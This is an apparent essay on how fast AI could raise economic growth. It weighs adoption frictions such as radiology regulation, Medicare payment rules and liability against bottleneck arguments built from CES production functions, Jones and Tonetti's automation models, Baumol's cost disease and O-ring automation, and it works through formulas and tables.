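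Newer systems cover much more of the job, but US companies are still introducing them as assistants. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray tool built on a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. The tool is cleared to detect suspected abnormalities and mark where they are (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The company Aidoc is developing AI that drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings. The system has an FDA breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but is not an approval (Reuter, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026). The rules for such systems are also unfinished. In an August 2026 announcement, the FDA asked for public comment on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

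Europe appears to have gone further. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, says that in September 2026 the company Vara obtained certification covering 32 countries for AI that reports normal breast-screening exams without direct review by a radiologist. Most screening exams are normal, so clinics that used the system this way would replace a large part of the radiologist's reading work. The certificate permits this use but doesn't show how many clinics have adopted it.

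Liability is a separate obstacle. If a radiologist signs a report that misses a tumour, the patient knows whom to sue. If no doctor signs, the hospital, the software company or both could be liable, and AI Frontiers points out that US law does not settle who pays. Better AI would make the risk cheaper to insure because it would miss fewer tumours. A company that trusted its system could accept the liability and include the cost in its price. Some patients and doctors would still want a person to answer for the decision, however rare the mistakes became.

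Payment rules give hospitals a stronger reason to keep radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for an imaging study only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation. A hospital that let AI interpret images alone would lose that income, however accurate the system was.

A change in payment rules can also increase the use of AI quickly. One AI tool measures plaque, the fatty deposits that narrow arteries, in CT scans of the heart. For years it had only a temporary billing code, and few private insurers paid for it. Insurers began to cover it widely in October 2025, and it received a permanent code in January 2026. According to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026), its use rose from 1.9 percent of these scans in the last quarter of 2025 to 7.1 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The number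 of sites billing for it rose from 345 to 865.

The figures come from MedScout, a company that sells data to device makers, and they don't separate the effect of payment from other causes. But slow learning and old computer systems don't easily explain why use nearly quadrupled in six months. About 93 percent of the scans still went without the analysis. The code also pays for analysis that AI adds to a scan, so it gives hospitals no reason to employ fewer radiologists.

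AI does not always save time either. In *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to check every finding. This problem is worse for rare diseases, because false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 people screened have cancer, and a tool flags 90 percent of the cancers and 5 percent of the healthy scans. For every 1,000 people, it will flag four or five real cancers and about 50 healthy scans. A more accurate tool would reduce the checking, so this limit, unlike the payment rule, shrinks as AI improves.

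Reading images is also only part of the work. Radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. If reading takes 40 percent of a radiologist's time and AI halves the reading time, each radiologist can handle 25 percent more patients. If the number of patients then grows by 3 percent a year, a hospital will again need its original number of radiologists after about seven and a half years.

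Demand for radiologists has exceeded supply. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports 7,469 open US radiology jobs in May 2026 and average pay of $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. The population is ageing and more people have health insurance, both of which would have raised demand with or without AI. Hospitals are also short of the technologists who take the images. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) puts the San Francisco Bay Area's shortfall at about 600 technologists, compared with about 2,920 now working there.

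Radiology is therefore weaker evidence for the friction-heavy view than the failed prediction suggests. Rules explain why a doctor still reads each image, but rising demand and the other work radiologists do explain much of the growth in employment. The shortage also makes the rules more expensive to keep, so a hospital that cannot hire a radiologist at $571,000 a year has a strong reason to lobby for a change in what Medicare will pay for.

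### The claim that people and organisations set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because its effects depend on four steps, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen.

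1. **Invention.** Researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
2. **Innovation.** Companies turn the method into products. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an AI code editor as an example.
3. **Early adoption.** People learn to use the products, for instance to make simple apps.
4. **Adaptation.** Organisations, laws and habits change to fit the technology.

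Faster invention does little to speed up adaptation. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that "diffusion barriers won't be overcome through capability improvement." They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from delaying its replacement is well known.

They add that earlier technologies have already sped up much of the work that software could easily speed up, and that the work that remains slow is often held back by regulation or other outside constraints. In some fields, competition also cancels the gain from AI. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write more and longer filings, neither is closer to winning and the court has more to read.

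Narayanan and Kapoor also object to treating access to AI as use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to only 12 percent in 2024.

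The ChatGPT figure can also support the other side. The obstacle was a menu that most users ignored. OpenAI later removed it with one design change, making the product choose the thinking model automatically, and use of that model rose dramatically.

Almost everyone accepts that several steps separate a capability from its economic effect, and Narayanan and Kapoor call their own thesis "almost tautological" for many readers. Accepting this doesn't commit anyone to a forecast of decades, because the steps could take five years or fifty. The longer estimate depends on the history of earlier technologies and on a judgement that institutions will change no faster this time.

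Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their claim, because it is about how AI is used. Better evidence would come from a field where AI could clearly do most of the work. If firms there reorganised within two or three years, the forecast that this will take decades would look wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis may be mistaken, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

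They have since argued more explicitly for reform. In November 2026 they and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation called STABL. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions by whether someone takes AI's power to transform society seriously and whether they take the obstacles seriously. It argues that many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously, while defenders of existing professions and rules take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of society's transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change.

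Kapoor and colleagues use new medicines as an example. Technologists say that superintelligence will soon cure most diseases, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about trials, but think the sceptics should also ask whether testing can be made faster, perhaps partly through computer simulation. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

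If institutions set the pace of growth, as the friction-heavy view holds, and people can reform them, then that pace depends partly on politics. Someone could agree with the whole statement and still forecast rapid growth in a country that reformed quickly.

### How much regulation could cost Europe

In 2025, Florian Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund used Acemoglu's task formula as a starting point and projected that AI would raise Europe's productivity by about 1 percent over five years. They estimated that this gain would shrink by more than 30 percent if requirements for particular occupations, AI safety law and data privacy law halved AI's reach in the work these rules cover.

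The halving is an assumption, but the 30 percent loss it produces implies that regulated work accounts for about 60 percent of the total gain, because the formula adds up gains task by task. Rules that kept AI out of this work altogether would therefore remove roughly 60 percent of the gain.

Even such a large cut would not bring a capability-first forecast down to the level of a friction-heavy one. A 30 percent cut reduces the IMF's estimated gain from about 0.2 to 0.14 percentage points a year. If AI would otherwise add ten points to annual growth, a 30 percent cut leaves seven and a 60 percent cut leaves four. Regulation could then keep growth near its historical rate only if the regulated work also held back output elsewhere, an effect the formula does not include.

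### AI that works like a remote employee

One reply from supporters of the capability-first view, which AI Frontiers associates with Goldman Sachs, is that "What earns profits gets deployed." Investors pay to overcome obstacles when the returns are large, and AI may also speed up approvals. This argument is persuasive for installation work but less so for American health care, where payment rules help decide what earns a profit.

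A stronger reply, like Besiroglu's, is that AI may need little installation. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that joins a company as a new employee would. It gets an account, reads the internal documents, asks colleagues questions and uses the same software they do. Companies would have to build little for it, because they already have these things for their employees. What one copy learns about the firm could also be shared with thousands of others.

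Slow adoption of current AI systems may be a poor guide to how quickly companies will adopt more capable ones. Current systems need special connections, carefully written instructions and frequent checks. A system that could work out an unfamiliar job for itself would need far fewer of these. Aschenbrenner thinks companies may still be struggling to integrate weaker systems when more capable ones arrive, so the economic effect would come as a jump.

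Employers do not give new employees free access to the company's bank account. They check references, limit what each person can approve, and rely on people's fear of dismissal or prosecution. A company would need other reasons to trust AI workers. It would also need someone to direct them. If one manager can supervise ten workers, a thousand AI workers need a hundred managers, unless AI also does the supervising. Bryan considers this kind of organisational integration the main obstacle to getting value from AI. As a test, he challenged the hosts of Justified Posteriors to find one organisation that had changed its rules for buying software now that AI has changed how people make it.

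Radiology is a direct test of the remote-employee argument, because many radiologists already work remotely. A radiologist who reads scans at home for a hospital in another state generally needs a licence in the patient's state, and the hospital has to check the doctor's credentials. An AI system that did the work just as well would spare the hospital most of the integration work, but it would not have a licence. The argument is therefore strongest for work that requires no licence, such as programming, marketing and much of bookkeeping.

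### New firms in place of slow ones

New firms, which have less to reorganise, could also replace established companies that adopt AI slowly. The threat alone can make established firms reorganise faster. Bryan mentions research on the steel industry, where companies did so once small, cheaper mills endangered their survival.

Replacement still takes time. If new firms begin with 1 percent of a market and double their share every year, they reach half of it in almost six years. If their share grows by 50 percent a year, they need nearly ten. Either pace is much faster than electrification, but slow enough to spread a large gain over a decade. Established firms can also slow replacement by buying their challengers. Bryan thinks if the video rental chain Blockbuster had bought Netflix, specialists in choosing shop locations would have run it, and streaming would have arrived later.

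Regulation can restrict entry to a market or set requirements for each piece of work. A new insurer needs a licence to sell policies and enough money to pay claims, but it can then automate most of its windscreen claims. The licence delays the insurer's entry but doesn't determine how many people it employs. A new radiology company still needs a physician's final read for every Medicare patient, so it can outcompete rivals only by making each physician faster. Rules of this second kind limit labour substitution across the whole industry, including at new firms.

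Companies sometimes enter a market first and get permission later. In the same conversation, the economist Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts, recalled that Uber started in cities that had banned it and became so popular that politicians gave in. Bryan doubts that self-driving taxis will overcome regulation as easily. He expects all of the world's 500 largest cities to regulate them differently from human drivers in 2035, and would not be surprised if ten or more banned them. Uber could collect fares directly from passengers while its legal status was in dispute, whereas a hospital gets much of its money from insurers, who can refuse to pay for a scan that no physician has read.

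### Rivalry between states

Customers and competitors cannot easily replace a government, but another government might put pressure on it. Fradkin raised the possibility that zones where AI is allowed to do anything would out-produce everyone else. His co-host Seth Benzell said that when he suggests most of the world might save too little to get rapid growth from AI, Philip Trammell replies that one country will save more and eventually overwhelm the others. The same reasoning applies to regulation, because a country that lets AI work freely could become so much richer and better armed that its rivals would have to follow.

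The strength of this argument depends on how much growth the freer country gains. If it grows by 15 percent a year and its rival by 3 percent, its economy triples relative to the rival's in ten years, which governments would find hard to ignore. If it grows by 5 percent instead, doubling its relative size takes 36 years, and voters may prefer to keep their rules. Rivalry would therefore remove restrictions quickly only if AI had already produced very fast growth in some country, and it cannot explain how that first country achieved such growth.

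Rivalry also affects some industries more than others. Governments competing for military or industrial power have strong reasons to speed up permits for data centres, power stations and weapons factories. They have less reason to change who may read a mammogram or defend a client in court, because countries with looser rules do not draw those patients and clients away. Drugs that AI develops in a permissive zone would still need approval wherever the company wants to sell them. Bryan expects AI to make personalised medicines cheaply long before regulators allow their sale.

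Competition between states can also lead to restrictions. Bryan expects that within two years governments will treat the most advanced AI like nuclear material and stop its open sale. Such a government might use AI heavily in its own laboratories and armed forces while keeping it from most private businesses. That could increase national power but raise GDP much less than general use would.

Very fast growth would also require physical construction on a scale that existing law does not permit. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have argued that the gains from AI could be large enough to overcome regulation, and that China's growth of about 10 percent a year shows such speeds are possible. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) replies that China was catching up from a much lower base. In a rich country, it argues, growth of 30 percent a year would imply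 "massive property rights violations and a broader institutional regime change." To build factories and power lines that quickly, governments would have to override landowners, planning rules and local objections everywhere at once. Governments have done this in wartime, so it is possible, but a forecast of explosive growth needs a reason why they would do it again.

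## Bottlenecks that remain after AI is adopted

If governments did override every such obstacle and every firm used AI wherever it worked, frictions would no longer limit output, but bottlenecks still would. At the insurer, AI now settles a windscreen claim in a minute, but a mechanic still has to fit the new glass. If the repair costs $400 and handling the claim used to cost $40, better claims software can cut the total cost by at most 9 percent, from $440 to $400.

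A law that reserves a task for people is a friction, because a legislature can repeal it without any advance in technology. A bottleneck lasts until someone finds a better way to do the task that causes it, so bottlenecks could keep growth near its historical rate even if firms adopted AI overnight.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why some services keep getting more expensive. Four musicians take as long to play a string quartet today as they did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces many times more. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or too few people would become musicians. Concerts therefore become more and more expensive compared with manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

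The same process can slow a whole economy. Suppose people always want one hour of care with every manufactured good. Factory productivity doubles every 20 years, but productivity in care never changes. Workers start out evenly split between the two sectors, and those the factories no longer need move into care.

| Years | Factory productivity growth | Growth of total output | Share of workers in care at the end |
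|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 3.5% a year | 1.4% a year | 67% |
| 21–40 | 3.5% | 0.9% | 80% |
| 41–60 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 89% |

Factory productivity doubles at a steady rate, but each doubling frees fewer workers for other work than the last. If AI improves some tasks very quickly and others not at all, it would speed up this movement of workers, and the economy would sooner consist mostly of work that AI does not improve.

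### A production function with bottlenecks

The care example assumes that people need the two things in fixed proportions. Economists usually relax this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). A production function gives the output that an economy gets from its inputs, which in this case are tasks:

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

- **Y** is total output.
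- **Yᵢ** is the amount of task *i* that people or machines carry out.
- **αᵢ** is the weight of task *i*, and the weights add up to one.
- **Σ** means adding up over all tasks.
- **σ** is the elasticity of substitution. If a task becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to another, people use about σ percent less of it relative to the other.

When σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1. With two groups of tasks, the function becomes

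Y = 1 / (α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂)

Suppose AI can do the first group of tasks but not the second. Each group has a weight of one half, the same number of workers, and a starting amount of 1, so output is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 1. AI then makes the first group free and unlimited, so 0.5/Y₁ shrinks to zero. If the workers in the second group carry on as before, output rises to 1 / 0.5 = 2, and further improvement in AI at the first group doesn't raise it any more.

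In this result, half of the workforce is idle. If those people move to the second group and do the work as well as the people already there, Y₂ doubles and output rises to 1 / (0.5/2), which is 4. The same AI, with the same bottleneck, can therefore double or quadruple output, depending on what the replaced workers do next.

Neither figure includes a date. The table shows how much each increase would add to annual growth if it took 10 or 40 years.

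| Total increase in output | Over 10 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 7.2% a year | 1.7% a year |
| Fourfold | 14.9% a year | 3.5% a year |

Bottlenecks limit how much larger AI can make the economy, while the pace of automation and retraining determines how quickly the economy reaches that limit. Someone who fully accepts the bottleneck argument could still expect ten years of growth near the top of Amodei's suggested range, but only if they believed that firms could automate half of all tasks, and half the workforce could change jobs, within a decade.

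### How much depends on the elasticity

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford have done the most detailed work on bottlenecks and AI, which they call "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for the gain when some tasks become unlimited and nothing else changes:

output after ÷ output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

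Here *s* is the share of the economy's spending that went to those tasks beforehand. The table applies the formula to several shares and elasticities.

| Share of spending on the tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

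Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent at most if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 or lower. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour at a third of GDP, or half of all labour income. With their elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output by 19 percent, which they round down to 18. At an elasticity of one or more, no task is essential, and an unlimited amount of any one task would make output unlimited.

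The 19 percent figure also rests on the assumption that the replaced workers add nothing elsewhere. If they moved into the remaining jobs and doubled the labour available there, the same production function would give a gain of about 48 percent. If the economy then doubled its buildings and machines to match, the gain would be about 140 percent. The 19 percent figure is small partly because it excludes both steps, although they would take years and some workers, such as accountants who become electricians, may do their new jobs poorly.

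No one has measured the elasticity between tasks directly, so Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that these estimates are an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to higher wages by giving a machine a task that a person used to do. This makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

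They also point to what businesses pay for computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have grown as it became cheaper. That share rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. This is good evidence that computing and the work around it have been complements so far. It does not show which tasks machines will be able to do in future, which enters the formula separately from the elasticity.

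### Explaining steady growth during two centuries of automation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply this reasoning to AI, which they treat as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. They ask how so much automation could fit with the steady growth of the twentieth century and a steady division of income between workers and owners of capital.

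Bottlenecks can explain why a country might automate for generations while its growth rate and income shares hardly change. Automation gives capital more tasks, which raises its share of income, but as machines improve, the tasks they already do become cheaper, which lowers that share. Growth and income shares stay fairly steady if the two effects roughly cancel. The model doesn't guarantee that this will last, however. Aghion and colleagues found that growth could become explosive if AI took over all the tasks in producing both goods and ideas.

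Their model assumed a pace of automation instead of measuring one. Jones and Tonetti set out to measure it.

### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti have revised their paper several times, most recently as a working paper that the National Bureau of Economic Research issued in November 2026, and their numbers have moved between versions. In the March 2026 version, a firm gives each task to people or to machines, whichever costs less. It switches to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the person mostly does not. Their central equation is:

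TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline combines people's improvement at their tasks with productivity growth from other sources. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the inputs are a baseline of −0.1 percent a year, a capital share of 0.35 and a gap of 3.6 percentage points between machines and people. Together they give TFP growth of about 1.2 percent a year, which matches the actual rate.

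Official statistics don't record how fast firms have automated tasks, so to find the baseline, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one by each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, firms automated about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. At that rate, the share of tasks done by people would halve roughly every 40 years.

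Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken on tasks beyond those they did in 1950. The economy would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth. Spending would have shifted away from the automated tasks as they became cheap, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero. Past growth came both from extending machines to more tasks and from improving them at the tasks they already did.

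The central finding, a measured gap between machines and people, depends heavily on the estimated pace of automation. If firms automated tasks at half that pace, the gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The January draft describes the ChatGPT estimates as the "key 'weak link'" in the results. The choice of elasticity matters less. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, freezing automation in 1950 still eliminates 57 percent of TFP growth.

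### Simulating the future

To make their forecast, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model, with the economy spending a fixed share of output on finding new ideas. These ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, so firms automate more tasks, output rises, and research spending rises with it. Bottlenecks slow each round of this cycle because research also requires many different tasks.

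They run the model under two assumptions about machines. In one run, machines keep improving at the pace of the past 70 years, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the March version, annual growth in output per person reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. The January draft put that gain at 19 percent, and Jones's slides for a talk in May put it at 15 percent.

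In the other run, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In the May slides, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. No real economy can have infinite income, so that date is only when the model breaks down.

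The fast run begins around 2020 with growth of more than 4 percent, about twice the actual rate. Its dates are therefore easier to defend if they are read as the number of years after machines across the economy start to improve as quickly as the run assumes, whenever that happens. Growth then reaches 10 percent or more about two decades after the change. Many technologists would consider that slow, but it would be extraordinary in economic history.

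Jones and Tonetti also compare three ways automation could end. If people keep 3 percent of tasks for ever, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year. If machines take over every task by some date, growth explodes. If the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth explodes in the faster run but settles at a high constant rate in the slower one. Yet in the slower run, the three paths are almost identical for the first 75 years. At that pace, whether some work stays human for ever hardly matters for a forecast that stops in 2050, and the pace of automation matters far more.

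A single number, Φ, determines whether growth in the model settles down or keeps accelerating. It measures how strongly the loop between ideas and automation reinforces itself, and Jones and Tonetti approximate it as

Φ ≈ (*h* + *x* / (1 − σ)) / *g*

where *h* is people's yearly improvement at their tasks, *x* is the yearly rate of automation and *g* is the economy's initial growth rate. In the slower run, 0.5 plus 1.43 times 1.7, divided by 3, is about 0.98. In the faster run the result is about 2. Below 1, growth settles at a constant rate, and above 1 it accelerates without limit if automation eventually reaches nearly every task.

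In the slower run, Φ is so close to 1 that an automation rate of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7 would put it just above 1. The model therefore cannot show that growth will stay moderate in the very long run. With the full version of the formula, growth in the slower run eventually settles at 19 percent a year. The forecast of moderate growth for the rest of this century is more reliable, because the economy approaches 19 percent growth extremely slowly.

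### Jones's own forecast

Jones drew on this work in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Summer 2026). He notes that an economist today has about 100 million times the computing power of the early 1970s but is not 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

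The article describes two possibilities for the next 25 to 30 years. In one, AI speeds up software, then research, then robotics, and economic growth accelerates sharply. In the other, AI is the latest of the great inventions that have kept US growth at 2 percent when it would otherwise have slowed. Jones considers both plausible and expects the outcome to fall between them. If AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links, annual growth might exceed 5 percent.

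The article's editor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, highlights one of its examples: if AI replaced all cognitive labour, and that labour made up half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19 percent. That figure is consistent with an elasticity of 0.2. With the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use, GDP would double. Both calculations assume the same AI capabilities, so this part of the disagreement is purely economic.

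Jones, a leading advocate of the bottleneck argument, still expects AI to have large effects eventually. In the May slides, he predicts that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. The AI company Anthropic approached him about a job after he had finished the article, and he has worked there since the end of June 2026 while on leave from Stanford.

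### Objections about what AI will be able to do

Jones and Tonetti think that for at least several decades people will keep some tasks, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and caring for a confused dementia patient at night. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that by about 2030 AI and robots will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. The post forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest simulation.

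Bayesian Investor's post accepts the model and attributes nearly all of the disagreement to when robots will match human workers. That dispute is about capability, and it would disappear if both sides assumed the same robots. The post argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when what a system learned on one task began to help it with others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. Bayesian Investor thinks robots now need mainly ordinary hardware engineering, more computing power and more data.

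The post goes further and suggests that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. That holds only if no other input becomes the weak link. The post forecasts that energy will limit growth after 2030, and Conversable Economist adds land and natural resources. In the CES function, an input that cannot expand quickly restrains output, whether it is nurses or power stations. If people were replaced, growth would then depend on how fast the economy could expand the supply of the next scarce input.

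The data scientist Dominic Coey makes a related objection in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). Coey proposes adding "digital workers" to the model as a separate kind of labour. In the simulations, human labour grows by about 1 percent a year, but digital labour would grow as fast as companies invested in it. If AI supplied nine extra workers for each person in the second group of tasks, output would rise tenfold, because only that group still limits it.

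The result holds only if AI can do the second group of tasks, and the original example assumes it can't. But some tasks may be bottlenecks only because running AI on them is still too expensive. In those cases, more chips would remove the bottleneck without any new invention. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion for the long run. In his model, growing computing power eventually automates all bottleneck work, and people may keep only work that growth does not depend on.

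### Objections that remain with the same AI

Coey's other objections would remain even if the two sides agreed about what AI can do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines by the same proportion at every task, but Coey expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are largest.

In the example with two groups of tasks, a 10 percent cut in the cost of the second group raises output by about 5 percent before AI. Once AI makes the first group free, all spending goes to the second, and the same cut raises output by about 11 percent. Investors would then have about twice as much incentive to look for ways to make that cut.

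A larger reward for saving labour does not guarantee that anyone will find a way to do it, however. Baumol's cost disease has raised that reward in schools, hospitals and care homes for decades, and those services still employ many people. AI might be better than past research at finding ways to save labour, but the forecast then depends on how much better, and two people who assume the same AI could still estimate that differently.

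Coey also objects that the model has either a person or a machine do the whole of each task, whereas many people use AI as a partner. An electrician whose AI assistant reads the old wiring plans and spots faults still has to pull the cables, but may finish 30 percent sooner. In the example, once the first group of tasks is free, output rises in proportion to productivity in the second. If AI made everyone in the second group produce 30 percent more, output would be 30 percent higher, even though AI had automated none of their tasks.

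This objection also weakens the string quartet as a model for human work in general. Few jobs are like a performance, where the labour is the product, though some customers may value a human teacher or nurse in a similar way. Most bottleneck jobs include travelling, planning, record-keeping or searching for information, and AI can shorten at least some of that. The part that AI cannot shorten limits the gain. If half of a nurse's shift is hands-on care that AI cannot speed up, removing everything else would at most double the number of patients the nurse could look after.

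The broadest objection is that numbers fitted to the past may not describe an economy with advanced AI. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find, with each doubling of the stock of ideas cutting the yield from a given amount of research by three-quarters. Coey argues that AI could change this by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. If each doubling cut the yield by only half, Φ in the slower run would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode instead of settling down. Coey adds that the model treats all ideas alike, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI.

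Jones and Tonetti partly anticipate this with the faster run, which breaks sharply with the past. But that run takes its pace from the computer industry, where people still did most of the research, so it may be too slow for a world in which AI does the research too. In a Berkeley lecture described by the blog Future Economist, Jones agreed that technologists had been right about AI's development over the last few years but suggested that they might overlook obstacles to its wide use.

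Coey offers no alternative forecast and concedes that "It takes a model to beat a model," but the objections still indicate which way the simulations may err. Targeted research, help for workers on the hardest tasks and easier discovery would all raise growth above the simulated paths. Scarce energy or materials would lower it, because in the model only savings limit how many machines the economy can build.

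## Thresholds: why replacing most work may differ from replacing some

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the economy eventually grows by 0.5 percent a year if people permanently keep 3 percent of tasks, but growth explodes if machines take over every task. This is a threshold effect, a change that appears only once automation passes a certain point. Where such thresholds exist, a forecast that extends AI's effects to date in a straight line could be badly wrong.

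If AI takes over half of the hour a person spends on a task, output per hour of human work doubles. At 90 percent, it is ten times the original level, and at 99 percent, a hundred times. Going from 98 to 99 percent doubles it, as going from zero to 50 percent does. At 100 percent, human time no longer limits output.

A job crosses a threshold when AI can do its last remaining task, and an economy crosses one when machines can supply labour as well as capital. Research crosses a threshold when AI produces the ideas that improve AI and everything else, and each round of improvement makes the next one larger.

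### The last task in a job

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring theory of production, in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. He named it after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break up after launch in 1986. The chances of getting each step right multiply, so excellent work on nine steps cannot make up for failure on the tenth.

Suppose a product takes ten steps and sells for $100 if they all go right, but is otherwise worthless. A worker who gets each step right 95 percent of the time makes a good product 60 percent of the time. AI then learns to do nine steps perfectly but gets the tenth right only half the time. Working alone, AI produces an average of $50 per attempt. If the worker does the tenth step, the average rises to $95, so the worker adds $45. Before AI, raising the success rate on that step from 50 to 95 percent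 added only $28, because one of the other nine steps often went wrong. The worker also now has time to do the tenth step for many more products.

If AI later reaches 95 percent on the tenth step as well, the worker adds nothing and there is no reason to employ anyone, even though progress on the other nine steps had made the worker more valuable.

The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply this idea to AI in their working paper *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, when a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker spends more time on the rest and does them better. Pay can therefore rise as AI takes over more of the job. Firms may also automate several tasks together or none at all, even if AI improves smoothly, because the gain from automating one task depends on whether the others are automated. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures of AI exposure that simply add up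 tasks overstate how many workers AI will displace.

A single task that AI can't do keeps some workers in the job, but not necessarily all of them. If AI does nine of ten equally long steps and customers buy no more of the product, a firm needs only a tenth of its staff. The O-ring argument is strongest where lower prices bring in many more customers, or where someone, such as a nurse on a night ward, has to be present throughout.

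The argument implies that forecasters can't conclude that a job will survive full automation just because employment held steady when AI had automated half of it, or that a job is about to disappear just because it has a high exposure score.

### Growth when machines supply the labour

For a whole economy, the threshold concerns how fast the input that limits output can grow. Today that input is mostly labour, and a country can build machines faster than it can raise and train workers.

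Let *Y* be a year's output, *K* the stock of capital, *s* the share of output that people save and invest, and *δ* the share of capital that wears out each year. The capital stock then changes by

change in *K* = *sY* − *δK*

Dividing by *K* gives its growth rate:

growth of capital = *s* × (*Y*/*K*) − *δ*

If capital can do all the work, including building more capital, then doubling capital doubles output, so output grows at the same rate as capital. With 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, that growth rate is 0.25 times output per unit of capital, minus 0.05.

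| Output per unit of capital | Saving × output per unit of capital | Growth after depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 15% |
| 1.4 | 35% | 30% |

The equation for capital also holds in today's economy, where capital is worth roughly three years of output. But if a country now doubled its saving rate, it would soon have more machines than people to work with them. Each new machine would add less, output per unit of capital would fall, and growth would return to its old rate. Once machines can supply the labour too, output per unit of capital stops falling. Saving 50 percent of output would then produce growth of 11.5 percent for as long as people kept saving that much, even at today's ratio of output to capital, 0.33.

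Trammell and Korinek's review of economists' models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), derives the same result without depreciation. It adds that if capital also becomes steadily more productive, output per unit of capital rises every year and growth keeps accelerating.

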